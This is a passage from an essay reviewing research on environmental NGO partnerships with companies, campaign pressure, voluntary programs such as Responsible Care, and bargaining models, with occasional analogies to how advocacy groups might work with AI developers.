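EDF repeated the approach with UPS, Starbucks and other companies, and later with Walmart. *Evaluating NGO-Corporate Partnership Effectiveness*, a Duke University master's project by Nichols-Vinueza, reports that about 90% of Walmart's environmental footprint lies outside its own operations. EDF and other groups therefore want the company to influence its suppliers, for example by getting farmers to reduce fertilizer runoff and food manufacturers to measure and cut their carbon emissions. By 2014 Walmart had 20 environmental alliances with nonprofits, universities and suppliers.

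Campaigners chose Home Depot for much the same reason. A partnership of this size could achieve far more than the McDonald's one did, but its results are harder to check. McDonald's could weigh its own garbage, whereas the farms and factories that supply Walmart belong to other companies. Those companies may have their own reasons for polluting less, so a drop in their pollution may not be due to the partnership.

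Rotterdam School of Management (2021) summarizes research by Wenjie Liu and Pursey Heugens on 168 multinationals that bought from Chinese manufacturers between 2014 and 2020. The multinationals that worked with Chinese environmental groups were better at managing their suppliers' environmental performance. In one case, Apple and an environmental group persuaded a Shanghai electronics factory to disclose seven years of pollution data.

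The researchers measured performance with an index that two environmental groups had developed, so a company could have scored well by doing what such groups recommend, even if its suppliers didn't pollute less. Collaboration had less effect where governments gave the environment higher priority, which suggests that partnerships and regulation were partly substitutes.

Partnerships can also change how a company makes decisions. The Nature Conservancy's work with Dow began with pilot projects to improve air and water around the company's plants. Nichols-Vinueza reports, citing Dow, that the company must now screen all new investment decisions for their value to ecosystems. How much this policy matters depends on how often it leads Dow to change or abandon a project.

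### Voluntary programs and the evidence from comparison groups

Researchers have better evidence on voluntary environmental programs, in which many companies agree to follow a shared code that goes beyond the law. Because a program has many members, researchers can compare them with similar companies that did not join. These programs differ from partnerships, though, and some involve no environmental group.

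The American chemical industry's trade association created one such program, Responsible Care, in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company decided how far to cut its pollution and assessed its own progress. One board member described enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." No outsider had to check the companies' assessments, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

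King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. For each facility they calculated

E = Σ w(c) × e(c),

where e(c) is the number of pounds of chemical c that it released in a year and w(c) is a weight for how toxic the chemical is. The weight is one divided by the number of pounds at which an accidental release becomes reportable. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility's total with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

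King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In their simpler analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program did harm. Neither analysis found that it helped. Because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that the program did not cause.

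The main difficulty is again that companies choose whether to join. If companies joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution, simply comparing members with non-members would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using the fact that companies generally join as a whole. For example, if local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, even though nothing has changed there. The Louisiana plant's membership then depends little on how hard that plant is to clean up, which allows a fairer test of the effect of membership.

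The study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that, on average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year of that decline. The uncorrected figures favor members, whose pollution by this measure fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% a year for non-members.

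The method has weaknesses too. It assumes that Dow would not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up more cheaply in Louisiana. Pollution per employee can also rise because automation reduces a plant's workforce. Even so, two studies with different methods did not find the program's promised benefit.

The industry replied that it had replaced the program's old codes with a modernized management system and that a new security program included third-party verification, according to a statement quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside checks seem to help in at least one other case, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management under which independent auditors certify companies. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covered thousands of American manufacturing facilities, found that the standard attracted companies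 with better environmental records and that adopting it led them to improve further.

But certification doesn't guarantee results. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* found 37 relevant studies of schemes that certify products as sustainable. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. A broader review from 2007, which Nichols-Vinueza cites, concluded that voluntary programs had a modest effect on environmental quality at best, compared with control groups.

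These results are limited evidence about partnerships. Responsible Care had no equivalent of EDF's staff in the restaurants, and its members set their own goals, so a partnership with an expert group and a specific target could do much better. The Responsible Care studies also measured only toxic emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as preventing accidents. King and Lenox found that non-members improved faster after 1990, and suggested as one possible explanation that the program drew attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the program's benefits.

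The studies show that joining a program is poor evidence of good conduct when nobody checks. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework and reports on its own compliance is in much the same position as an early member of Responsible Care. A partner could help a great deal by checking, if it can publish what it finds. EDF's staff apparently see the need for this. After interviewing 27 of them, Nichols-Vinueza recommended that groups like EDF help companies design strict standards and reporting, and bring in investors and more activist groups for additional oversight.

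### Money and independence

Partnerships often involve money. *Shades of Green* (Hoffman, 2009) examined the business ties of 69 American environmental groups with large budgets. Of these, 44 had ties to a total of 664 corporations, and 25 had none. Groups with business ties had an average budget of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the others. Corporate money may explain some of this gap, but companies may also prefer to work with groups that are already large and well known.

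Hoffman describes a choice between influence and autonomy. A group with no corporate ties can say what it likes but has little direct influence over companies. Having many ties gives a group influence but also more to lose by using it. Some groups seem to protect their autonomy by avoiding ties to the industry they most want to change. Only 29% of the groups that focused on forestry had ties to the forest and paper industry, which Hoffman thinks could be deliberate, to avoid being co-opted.

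The Sierra Club accepted terms that EDF had ruled out in its partnership with McDonald's. It let Clorox use its logo to market "green" cleaning products in exchange for a percentage of sales, according to The Conversation's *Green NGOs cannot take big business cash and save planet*. The club would have lost income by publicly reporting a problem with the products. It also accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Chesapeake Energy. Outsiders had good reason to wonder whether the money affected the club's views on gas, even if it never did.

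The article's broader charge is greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is. It argues that partnerships improve individual products while legitimizing an economy in which total consumption keeps rising. EDF replied in a comment that it takes no money from the companies it works with, and called the objection to partnerships in general short-sighted.

A group that refuses money answers only part of the criticism. Lyon's point that an endorsement can increase a product's sales, and so its total pollution, applies to unpaid endorsements too. Unpaid outside evaluators of AI models can also have a conflict of interest, because they depend on developers for access. EDF's ban on the use of its name was probably at least as important as its refusal of payment, because the ban limited what McDonald's could gain from the partnership without changing its practices.

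### Objections from supporters and allies

A group that wants to work with a company may also have to persuade its own side. *Frenemies* (Odziemkowska, 2022) covers dealings between 136 American environmental groups and the Fortune 500 companies from 1988 to 2012. The data include more than 1,800 clashes but only 357 partnerships. Odziemkowska and her assistants spent nearly four years coding more than 160,000 documents by hand for an earlier version of the data (Reischauer, *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*).

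Odziemkowska found that partnerships fail to form when a group's supporters, or the other groups around it, define themselves by their opposition to companies. Companies tend to make this worse by looking for a partner after a campaign has damaged their reputation, when working with them looks most like helping the enemy. The companies that environmentalists consider most harmful may therefore find it hardest to get advice, although they could gain the most from it.

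Some groups avoid much of this hostility. Those that cooperated with confrontational groups instead of competing with them found it easier to form partnerships. Friend or Foe cites shared board members and past joint campaigns as ties that make it easier to raise the subject of working with a company. Groups that specialize in collaboration also face less hostility, because nobody expects them to protest. A group that boycotts a company one year and advises it the next is more likely to confuse its allies.

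The earlier version of the study adds that campaigns led to partnerships only when the wider movement accepted collaboration and the company's reputation suggested it would keep its word. This caution is sensible, but it makes existing partnerships a poor guide to what would happen if a group worked with a company its allies distrust.

### After the BP oil spill

Supporters can also punish a group for a partnership long after it begins. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. *Bad Company* (McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes, 2021) found that environmental groups that had worked with oil and gas companies before the spill lost public support afterwards, while those that had campaigned against the industry received more contributions.

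Groups with a record of collaboration lost 61% of their contributions on average, while confrontational groups gained only slightly, according to a summary that UC Davis published under the same title. An early version of the research, described in Chicago Booth's *2017* (2018), used groups that had had no dealings with BP as the comparison. This makes it less likely that the recession or a general decline in giving explains the result.

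After the Deepwater Horizon spill, supporters penalized environmental groups for working with any oil and gas company, including those with no part in the accident. Yet PLOS's *2010 Deepwater Horizon accident did not harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022) reports that the spill damaged BP's reputation but not those of other oil companies, and that it had no significant effect on BP's share returns in the medium to long term. By these measures, some of the groups that partnered with the industry suffered more lasting damage than the industry did.

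The 61% figure comes from a single disaster and probably a small number of groups, since only some of the 357 partnerships involved oil and gas. Contributions could also have fallen partly because the oil companies themselves gave less after the spill. But donors' anger is a plausible explanation, especially since groups that had opposed the industry gained contributions.

The spill also made groups less willing to collaborate with companies, including those outside oil and gas. Bad Company concludes that groups cannot fully protect themselves against this kind of risk. EDF's terms with McDonald's, for example, would not have helped if donors objected to the association itself. A group that works with one AI developer could likewise lose support after a serious accident at another. The danger is probably greatest for groups that rely on donations from the public rather than on a few large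 funders, who can learn the details of a partnership before deciding whether to withdraw.

### What a partner can find that a critic cannot

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that partners can obtain technical changes that outsiders would not know to ask for. At McDonald's, anyone could see the foam clamshells and demand their removal, but finding the waste behind the counter required access to the restaurants. Most of the measured reduction came from behind the counter. Even Keith Magnuson, the company's director of operations development, told the Roanoke Times that he was "somewhere between surprised and shocked" at how much of its garbage McDonald's could avoid.

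EDF has since tried this kind of work in many organizations at once. Its Climate Corps program places graduate students in companies, universities and government bodies to work on energy projects, with technical advice and support from EDF. Schifeling and Soderstrom (2022), in *Advancing Reform*, report 764 projects at 394 organizations between 2008 and 2016. They found that outside help was especially important for students coming up with new solutions in organizations that had already done either very little or a great deal about climate change.

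Their explanation is that an organization needs some support for an issue before anyone can act on it, but established policies can leave little room for new ideas. A beginner may lack the expertise to develop a proposal, while an experienced organization may have the expertise but also fixed routines for using it. Frontier AI developers with large safety teams are closer to the experienced organization, so an outside partner could be useful even where a company's own staff know more about its models than the partner does.

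The study is limited evidence that partnerships work, because EDF helped fund it, every host had volunteered, and it measured the creation of new solutions, which an organization might never use. But Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) also found that protests and lawsuits led companies to file more patents on the issues activists raised, generally within the companies' existing expertise, while collaborations led them to combine knowledge from outside their usual fields.

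## How one group's threat can strengthen another group's bargaining position

EDF gave McDonald's good advice but had no way to make the company take it. A group in that position may get more from a company if another group is threatening a campaign, because the company then has something to lose by turning the first group away. Baron and colleagues built a model of this effect in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* and had members of the public play it as an online game.

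### Two companies bid for one partner

The model has two companies and two groups. The companies, Adcom and Tracker, identify internet users for advertisers. Adcom already has a basic privacy policy and Tracker has none. PrivacyPlus, the cooperative group, will endorse one company in return for stronger privacy protection. Stryker, the confrontational group, will campaign against the company that PrivacyPlus turns down. The game has four steps:

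1. PrivacyPlus decides whether to give Stryker money for its campaign.
2. Both companies learn how much harm the campaign would do, and each offers PrivacyPlus a privacy policy of a certain strength.
3. PrivacyPlus picks a company, which adopts the policy it offered and receives the endorsement.
4. Stryker campaigns against the other company, which gives in.

A policy's strength is the advertising revenue the company gives up by adopting it. Let r be the value of the endorsement, h the harm from the campaign and x a company's offer, all in dollars. The company that wins the endorsement nets r − x, which is usually negative, and the other company loses h. Winning is better than losing as long as x is less than r + h, so competition pushes both offers up to r + h.

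Suppose the endorsement is worth $20 and the campaign would cost $30. If Tracker offers $40, Adcom can offer $41 and lose $21 overall, which is better than losing $30 to the campaign. Tracker then has the same reason to outbid Adcom, and the bidding stops only at $50. At that price, the winner loses $30 after counting the value of the endorsement, the same amount the other company loses to the campaign. In this model, the partner company makes the larger change.

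The two groups are complements by the test given earlier if Stryker can afford only one campaign. Without Stryker, the companies would offer PrivacyPlus only the $20 that its endorsement is worth. Without PrivacyPlus, Stryker would win $30 from a single target. Those gains add up to $50, but together the groups win $80, with $50 coming from the partner and $30 from the target. The extra $30 arises because a single campaign puts pressure on both companies. If Stryker could afford to campaign against both, it would win $60 alone, and PrivacyPlus would add only the $20 value of its endorsement. Combining the approaches therefore produces a bonus only when campaigners can't afford to target every company.

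### When the partner has a favorite

A cooperative group may prefer one company to another. Baron and colleagues allow for this by supposing that PrivacyPlus would accept somewhat less from Adcom than from Tracker. The companies don't know how much less. They know only that the figure is equally likely to fall anywhere within a certain range, which can include negative numbers if PrivacyPlus might prefer Tracker. Let u be the top of the range and m its average. The offers are then

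x(A) = r + ⅔h(A) + ⅓h(T) − u + ⅔m

for Adcom, and

x(T) = r + ⅔h(T) + ⅓h(A) − u + (4/3)m

for Tracker, where h(A) and h(T) are the harms that Stryker threatens to do to each.

Each extra dollar of endorsement value still raises both offers by a dollar. A company's offer also includes two-thirds of the harm it is threatened with and one-third of the harm its rival is threatened with. The rival's harm matters because a rival facing more harm will bid more, and the company has to match some of the increase. If Stryker threatens both equally, the two harm terms add up to h, as before.

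The last two terms reflect uncertainty and favoritism. If the companies are unsure what PrivacyPlus prefers, offering slightly less than a rival makes defeat only a little more likely, whereas it would make defeat certain if both knew that the higher offer wins. Both companies therefore offer less. If PrivacyPlus has no favorite on average, m is zero and both offers fall by u. If it tends to favor Adcom, Tracker has to offer ⅔m more than Adcom.

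For example, if the range runs from −$2 to $8, then u is 8 and m is 3. With the same endorsement and campaign as before, Adcom offers $44 and Tracker $46, instead of $50 each. PrivacyPlus still chooses Adcom 60% of the time. On average Adcom loses $26.40 and Tracker $28.40, so being the likely favorite is worth $2. A company therefore has some reason to build a good reputation before anyone threatens it. If the cooperative group keeps companies uncertain about its preferences, it has to accept smaller concessions.

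### Paying for the other group's campaign

PrivacyPlus benefits from Stryker's threat, so it may be worthwhile for PrivacyPlus to pay to make the threat bigger. Stryker has $10 of its own to spend. The table uses the harm figures from the experiment and leaves out favoritism.

| Gift to Stryker | Harm from campaign | Each company's offer | PrivacyPlus's gain, less gift | Both groups' gains, less gift |
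|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $50 | $50 | $80 |
| $10 | $45 | $65 | $55 | $100 |
| $20 | $52 | $72 | $52 | $104 |

The first $10 raises each offer by $15, and the second raises each by $7. A cooperative group that cares only about what it wins itself should therefore give $10. If it also values what Stryker wins, it should give $20, because the second $10 brings in $7 from the partner and $7 from the target. According to the players' instructions, each $10 gift would cost PrivacyPlus $12 in future achievements. This doesn't change either choice, but it cuts the net benefit of the second gift from $4 to $2.

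In the general version of the model, a cooperative group pays half the cost of the campaign if it values both groups' gains, and less than half if it values only its own. Each extra dollar of harm wins a dollar from each company, but a campaigner who counts only the dollar from its own target will spend too little. The cooperative group corrects this by paying half the campaigner's costs.

A donor who doesn't mind which group gets the credit should reason in the same way. This is the theoretical case for funding both kinds of group. The groups don't need to deal with each other, and it may be safer if they don't, since critics can use a group's ties to a more extreme one against it. For example, critics of the animal rights group PETA have used congressional hearings to allege that it supports a publication tied to the more extreme Animal Liberation Front.

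Baron and colleagues point to the Tides Foundation, which in 2013 gave $97,000 to RAN and more than $100,000 each to several other groups, including EDF. These grants fit the theory, but they don't show that Tides had it in mind, since a foundation that simply liked environmental groups might have made the same ones. They were also a tiny part of the more than $90 million Tides gave away that year.

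Donors can also influence a group by choosing who runs it. Heyes and Oestreich (2017) modeled a group that tries to shape a community's attitude toward business, and concluded that its funder will typically want a leader whose values differ from the funder's own. A moderate donor may therefore support a radical leader for strategic reasons rather than out of agreement.

### What people did in the online game

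Baron and colleagues recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each player one role. They kept 837 responses after dropping people who seemed not to understand the game. Players earned $1.00 to $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes' work. The players did not play live against each other, so the researchers drew players at random and combined their choices in simulated games. They aimed to measure how people behave in these roles rather than to test the theory.

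Many of the 161 people who played PrivacyPlus missed the benefit of paying for Stryker's campaign. About 32% gave nothing, half gave $10 and 17% gave $20. Most said they wanted to maximize what both groups achieved, but only a quarter of those players gave $20, the amount that would have done so. Of the players who cared only about their own results, 60% gave nothing, although giving $10 would have produced a better result for them. Players gave more if they thought PrivacyPlus depended on Stryker. Players were deliberately not told that a gift would raise the companies' offers, and people who run such groups for a living would probably notice the connection more often.

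On average, players in the companies' roles offered $8 to $14 less than the $50, $65 and $72 that the simple model predicts. In the simulated games, where the harm averaged $41 to $43, Adcom's average offer was about $48 to $50 and Tracker's about $51 to $52, compared with a predicted $61 to $63. Favoritism explains only part of the gap. After allowing for the favoritism they estimated, the researchers would still have expected offers of about $57 to $61.

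Offers rose with the threatened harm, as the model predicts, but the researchers had excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm increased. They reasoned that these players had made a mistake or misunderstood the game. That is plausible, but the exclusion also removed the responses that most clearly contradicted the prediction, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Although a computer drew both companies' offers from the same range, 69% of PrivacyPlus players chose Adcom, the company that already had a privacy policy. They were more likely to choose it if they expected a strong policy from their partner, so the preference may partly have been a judgment about which company would deliver one.

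Campaigners favored Adcom too. In a version that let them set a separate budget for each target, they spent about $12 campaigning against Adcom and $21 against Tracker. Adcom's average offer to PrivacyPlus then fell to between $39 and $45, while Tracker's stayed at $52 to $53. Spending less against the more responsible company therefore weakened the cooperative group's position with that company. Leniency may still be worthwhile if the prospect of it persuades other companies to improve early, but the game could not be used to measure that because Adcom's policy was already in place when play began.

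Sociologists say that radicals can also help moderates by making them look more reasonable in comparison. Baron and colleagues found that players' perceptions of the groups had little effect on the bidding or the funding. But a short briefing about two invented groups is unlikely to produce the feelings that years of real protest might.

### What the bargaining advantage depends on

Real partnerships usually protect a company only in part, not completely as in the model. Baron and colleagues suggest that some environmental campaigners may have backed off from Walmart because it was working with EDF, but union-backed groups kept targeting it over its opposition to unions. PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years, until 2009, but in 2004 a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, attacked two of the company's California restaurants.

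The partner can win less if the partnership prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents a share s, the winning company ends up with r − x − (1 − s)h, while the loser still gets −h, so the bidding stops at r + sh. If the partnership prevents half the harm, the offer falls from $50 to $35. Giving Stryker $10 would then raise the offer by only $7.50, so a cooperative group that counted only its own gains would give nothing. If the partnership prevented none of the harm, the companies would offer $20 however much harm the campaign threatened.

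The case of the office supplies chain Staples shows how hard it can be to judge whether one group's threat strengthens another's bargaining position. Greenpeace agreed to work with Staples to monitor a forest pledge involving a paper supplier accused of deforestation in Indonesia. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) criticized Staples anyway and protested at its stores. Baron and colleagues take this as an example of RAN making Greenpeace a more appealing partner. But if Staples had hoped that working with Greenpeace would protect it from protests, RAN's actions gave other companies a reason to offer Greenpeace less. Campaigners most help a group that works with companies when they threaten a company before it makes an agreement and leave it alone after it makes an adequate one.

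That is easier if the groups want the same thing, as they do in the model, but AI safety groups only partly agree. PauseAI, which wants a pause, might keep protesting against a developer that had agreed only to better testing. A group that wanted better testing could still gain from PauseAI's pressure, but would have less reason to pay for that pressure if it thought a pause was a bad idea.

The companies also have to compete for a partner, because PrivacyPlus can work with only one of them. The World Wildlife Fund's Climate Savers program similarly selects a single company in an industry. A group that will work with any company that asks cannot make them compete for its partnership. METR works with several AI developers at once, so it has less of this bargaining power but sees more of the industry.

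Another assumption is that the target always gives in. If Tracker endured the campaign without giving in, it would still suffer the harm, so the companies would still bid as much for PrivacyPlus's protection. But Stryker would win nothing. A donor who valued both groups' gains should then give Stryker only $10, because the second $10 would bring in $7 from the partner and nothing from the target. After a few such failures, Stryker might give up campaigning and companies might stop fearing it.

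Refusals would also change which company each group ends up with. In Baron's earlier model, *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, the cooperative group has no preference between companies if they would accept the campaigner's demand. If they would reject it, the cooperative group chooses a socially responsible company and the campaigner targets one that cares only about profit. This sorting could make partnerships look more effective than they are.

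The model assumes that the winning company always keeps its promise. Suppose instead that Adcom would deliver everything it promised and Tracker only half. Each can afford to deliver up to $50 worth, so Adcom could offer up to $50 and Tracker up to $100. If PrivacyPlus believed both offers, Tracker could win by promising $51 and would deliver only $25.50. A strong threat can therefore produce bigger promises from the companies least likely to keep them, unless the partner can check what they do. The model also measures a policy by its cost to the company rather than by how much it reduces risk.

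### Publicizing good companies or exposing bad ones

Groups can influence companies by telling the public which ones behave well, without endorsing or attacking them. In *The Informational Role of Non-Governmental Organizations to Induce Self-Regulation*, Glachant and Moineville (2012) concluded that a group with a small budget does best by praising good companies, and a group with a large budget by exposing bad ones.

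In their model, each company decides whether to behave responsibly, at a cost c that varies evenly between 0 and 1 across companies. Customers, employees or investors would reward a responsible company by 1 more than an irresponsible one, but they can't tell which is which. The group publicizes a responsible company with probability g and exposes an irresponsible one with probability b, and its budget limits the sum of the two. Let p be the chance, in the public's estimation, that a company it has heard nothing about is responsible. A company then behaves responsibly if

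c ≤ g(1 − p) + bp.

Praise raises a company's reputation from p to 1, while exposure lowers it from p to 0. When the public expects little of companies, p is low and praise is the stronger incentive. Exposure is stronger when the public expects a lot. A group with a small budget gives companies little reason to improve, so the public rightly expects little and praise works better.

Praise works better until the budget reaches two-thirds, and exposure works better after that. With a budget of 0.4, praise leads about 31% of companies to behave responsibly, while exposure leads none to do so. With a budget of 0.9, the figures are about 72% for praise and about 89% for exposure.

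Exposing bad companies can fail even with a larger budget. In an example from Fleckinger, Glachant and Moineville (2015), *Incentives for Quality in Friendly and Informational Environments*, a group exposes two-thirds of bad companies and praises none. One possible result is that half of all companies behave well. Another is that none do, because the public already assumes the worst, so exposure does a bad company no further harm and a good company cannot stand out. In Glachant and Moineville's version, even a small chance of praise removes the second outcome. A group that mostly exposes bad conduct should therefore still publicize some good conduct.

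This model supports a division of labor less than the bidding model does. Splitting a budget between praise and exposure is never the best choice, and several groups that choose separately end up all praising or all exposing, even if the other strategy would work better. With five equally funded groups, exposure becomes the better strategy once each can cover about 20% of companies, but all five can remain stuck praising because no group gains by switching alone. The models differ because Stryker can harm a company directly and force it to seek protection, whereas the groups in this model can only inform the public.

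Partnerships still help in the disclosure model. If a company can pay a group to guarantee a report on its conduct, and the price is low enough, every responsible company pays. The public then assumes that any company without a partner is irresponsible. With a budget of 0.4 and a price of 0.2, the share of responsible companies rises from 31% to 80%. But Glachant and Moineville assume that the public believes whatever a group reports, even about a company that pays it. The Sierra Club's deal with Clorox is a reason to doubt that assumption.

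The advice to specialize also depends on the assumption that praise and exposure each use up part of a group's budget. Often the same investigation can reveal good or bad conduct, so the group doesn't know beforehand whether it will praise the company or expose it. Fleckinger and colleagues acknowledge that if covering both costs no more than covering one, the best policy is to report good and bad conduct equally often. An outside evaluator of AI models is probably closer to this case, because it pays for the tests before it knows whether the results will embarrass the developer.

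## How partnership and pressure can weaken each other

In the bidding model, a company offers a partner more when a campaign is threatening it, but research on real companies suggests that partnerships and campaigns can also weaken each other. Kate Odziemkowska, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, studied companies' dealings with environmental groups in two projects with different coauthors. One found that campaigns and partnerships each had less effect on innovation when the partnership followed the campaign. The other found that a partnership with one group reduced protests by others. Still, some campaigns have led to effective agreements, including a pact on Brazilian soy that protected parts of the Amazon for almost two decades before the traders left it in 2026.

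### Patents after campaigns and partnerships

*How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* (Odziemkowska and Zhu, 2025) examines whether dealing with environmental groups led companies to invent more climate technology. The data cover 500 large American companies and 136 groups from 1988 to 2012, according to a summary by the business school Católica Lisbon. Odziemkowska and Zhu compared companies that groups had campaigned against or worked with on climate issues to companies that had no such dealings but had similar records of climate innovation and similar relations with the environmental movement.

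Campaigns and partnerships encouraged different kinds of invention, as described earlier, but both effects were smaller when a partnership followed a campaign.

Three companies provide examples of these patents. Groups targeted the power company Allegheny Energy over pollution, and two years later it applied for patents on ways to curb sulfur dioxide. It had applied for none related to air emissions or climate change in the previous two decades, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When opposites attract*. Walmart patented a solar heating system after it began working with EDF on solar energy in 2007. Chevron's green patents rose from an average of 18 a year to 30 in 2010, the year after Greenpeace protests and lawsuits. Because the increase came so soon, some of the research had probably started before the protests.

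Several percentages from this research are easy to confuse. *Friend or Foe*, an earlier draft of the published study, found the 7% rise in climate patents after campaigns and a 12% rise in novel patents after partnerships. It counted a patent as novel if no earlier patent had combined the same technology classes. The published study matched companies somewhat differently, so the draft's figures are only a rough guide to its results. An early analysis of oil and gas companies that worked with activists found a much larger increase in novel climate patents, of 300% to 400%. Increases that large are easy to reach from a low base, since going from one patent to four is a 300% rise.

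Even the 12% is smaller than it sounds. Many companies have no patents in a given year, so the draft adds one to every patent count before taking logarithms. For a company that would otherwise have no novel climate patents, the estimate amounts to roughly one extra patent on the issue in question every six to eight years, while the typical partnership lasted about three years.

The draft is also weak evidence that campaigns produce more patents than partnerships do. In one analysis, each additional action against a company was associated with about 12% more climate patents, and each additional partnership with about the same increase. The partnership estimate was less precise, and the draft treats only the campaign effect as established. The campaign figure falls to 7% when the analysis also counts campaigns against other companies in the same industry, which were associated with a 4% rise.

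### Why a late partnership may add less

Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that after a campaign, companies may seek a partner for legitimacy rather than to learn. This is plausible, but a sincere company could show the same pattern. Research managers told Odziemkowska and Zhu that they watch activists for signs of future demand, and if a campaign has already persuaded a company to work on a problem, a partner may have less to add. Companies that seek a partner only after an attack may also have been less interested in the issue to begin with.

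A late partnership can still be productive. The public had already turned against foam packaging when McDonald's began working with EDF, but EDF's staff helped the company find savings unrelated to foam.

Under the test for complementarity, campaigns and partnerships are substitutes if each has less effect when combined with the other. A company may still change more when it faces both. Suppose that pressure alone would lead to 10 extra patents and partnership alone would also lead to 10, but that each keeps only a share k of its effect when a company faces both. Together they lead to 20k extra patents. If k is 0.75, that is 15, more than either approach would produce alone. If k is 0.4, it is 8, fewer than either would produce alone. Combining them produces more patents than using one only if k is above one half, so a group deciding whether to add a second approach needs to know how much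 the effects shrink.

These results concern companies that took on a partner after a campaign. Campaigning against a company that already has a partner could work differently.

### What patents reveal about conduct

Patents are convenient for researchers because they have dates, government examiners check them, and their technology classes let researchers match an invention to a group's complaint. They also take more effort than a press release, so they are useful evidence alongside Hiatt and colleagues' finding that protests mostly changed how oil and gas companies presented themselves.

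But a company may never use an invention it patents. *Firm-Level Green Innovation Beyond Patents* points out that some patents never reach the market, and that the companies that invent green technology often don't adopt it. A company can also invent clean technology while still expanding its dirtiest business.

Patents can still lead to lower pollution elsewhere. *Climate Innovation and Carbon Emissions* (2026) studied American companies and their suppliers. When the share of climate patents among a supplier's patents was one standard deviation higher, its existing customers' direct emissions fell by about 11% over the next five years. A campaign that leads an equipment maker to invent climate technology could therefore do good that doesn't show up in the company's own emissions.

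Patents are hard to place between a promise and a result because they show that a company has worked on a problem, but not that it has adopted a policy or reduced a risk. An AI developer's published safety research has the same limitation, since it may help other developers without changing how the company tests or releases its own models.

### Fewer protests from everyone else

In the second project, Odziemkowska and McDonnell measured conflict instead of innovation, studying dealings between 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. How much a partnership reduced protests, boycotts and lawsuits by other groups depended on the partner. They describe two ways a partnership could have this effect.

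One way partnership can weaken pressure is through personal connections. A partner that knows other groups well can tell them privately that the company is serious about changing. *The Allies of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), an early version of the research, measured these connections by shared board members.

The other way a partnership protects a company is through the partner's public reputation. If a group known for attacking companies agrees to work with one, even strangers may conclude that the company has earned the group's cooperation. Groups seen as confrontational and authentic therefore give a company more protection. Criticism from the media and others outside the movement also declined.

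Selection is a serious problem here because a company may look for a partner at the height of a campaign, when the protests might have died down anyway. Odziemkowska and McDonnell dealt with this by using differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to how much conflict the company faced. For example, a group might become more open to partnerships because it hires a new director. Some companies then gain a partner for reasons unrelated to the protests against them, so a later fall in protests is more likely to be a result of the partnership. The method fails if whatever made the group more open to partnerships also made other groups friendlier to companies.

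Protests against a company may fall because it has improved and its critics know it, or because people the critics trust have vouched for a company that has hardly changed. The title of the early version, "Co-opting Contention," suggests the second explanation, while the published study refers more neutrally to partners sharing "affirming information." To tell which is right, researchers would have to check whether pollution or violations fell along with the protests.

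This finding also complicates the test for complementarity, which assumes that pressure stays in place when a group adds cooperation. In the invented example given earlier, a developer has a 40% chance of adopting and keeping a policy under pressure alone, 30% with cooperation alone and 50% with both. Suppose a new partnership has a probability q of making the campaigners leave. The developer's chance is then

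50 − 20q

percent. If q is more than one half, the partnership makes the policy less likely, even though using both approaches would give the best result.

As in the bidding model, losing pressure matters less if the partner has already secured a strong policy and can check that the company follows it. If the partner has only started a dialogue, it may have given away another group's leverage without gaining anything in return.

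### What campaigners say about partners

Campaigners have mixed feelings about groups that work with companies. For *Of Small Steps and Big Leaps*, Arnold (2021) interviewed managers at 18 Swiss nonprofits. Eight of the nonprofits were mainly confrontational, six were mainly collaborative and four were in between.

The confrontational groups saw some advantages in other groups partnering with companies. Campaigns are expensive and may fail, and public attention fades. A partner can keep working with a company afterwards and secure improvements for people who cannot wait for a complete victory. Campaigners often felt unable to do this themselves because their supporters valued their independence. Companies were also taking legal action against critical reports more often, so the groups had to spend more on checking their claims.

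Campaigners complained mainly that partners made weak voluntary schemes look respectable. A company could join an undemanding scheme, point to the nonprofits that supported the scheme, and dismiss everyone else as radical. Campaigners also thought partners became too reluctant to criticize companies in public, although one manager said some partners admitted privately that outside pressure improved their bargaining position.

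They thought a partnership shielded a company most when the partner was a former critic. One manager described a successful campaign in which a collaborative group negotiated with a company while the manager's own group published evidence of wrongdoing. The manager thought this would have been much harder if the negotiating group had once been a campaigning group, because the company could have dismissed the remaining critics more easily. This fits Odziemkowska and McDonnell's finding about confrontational partners. A group with a long record of criticizing AI developers should therefore ask for more than an ordinary adviser would before agreeing to work with a developer.

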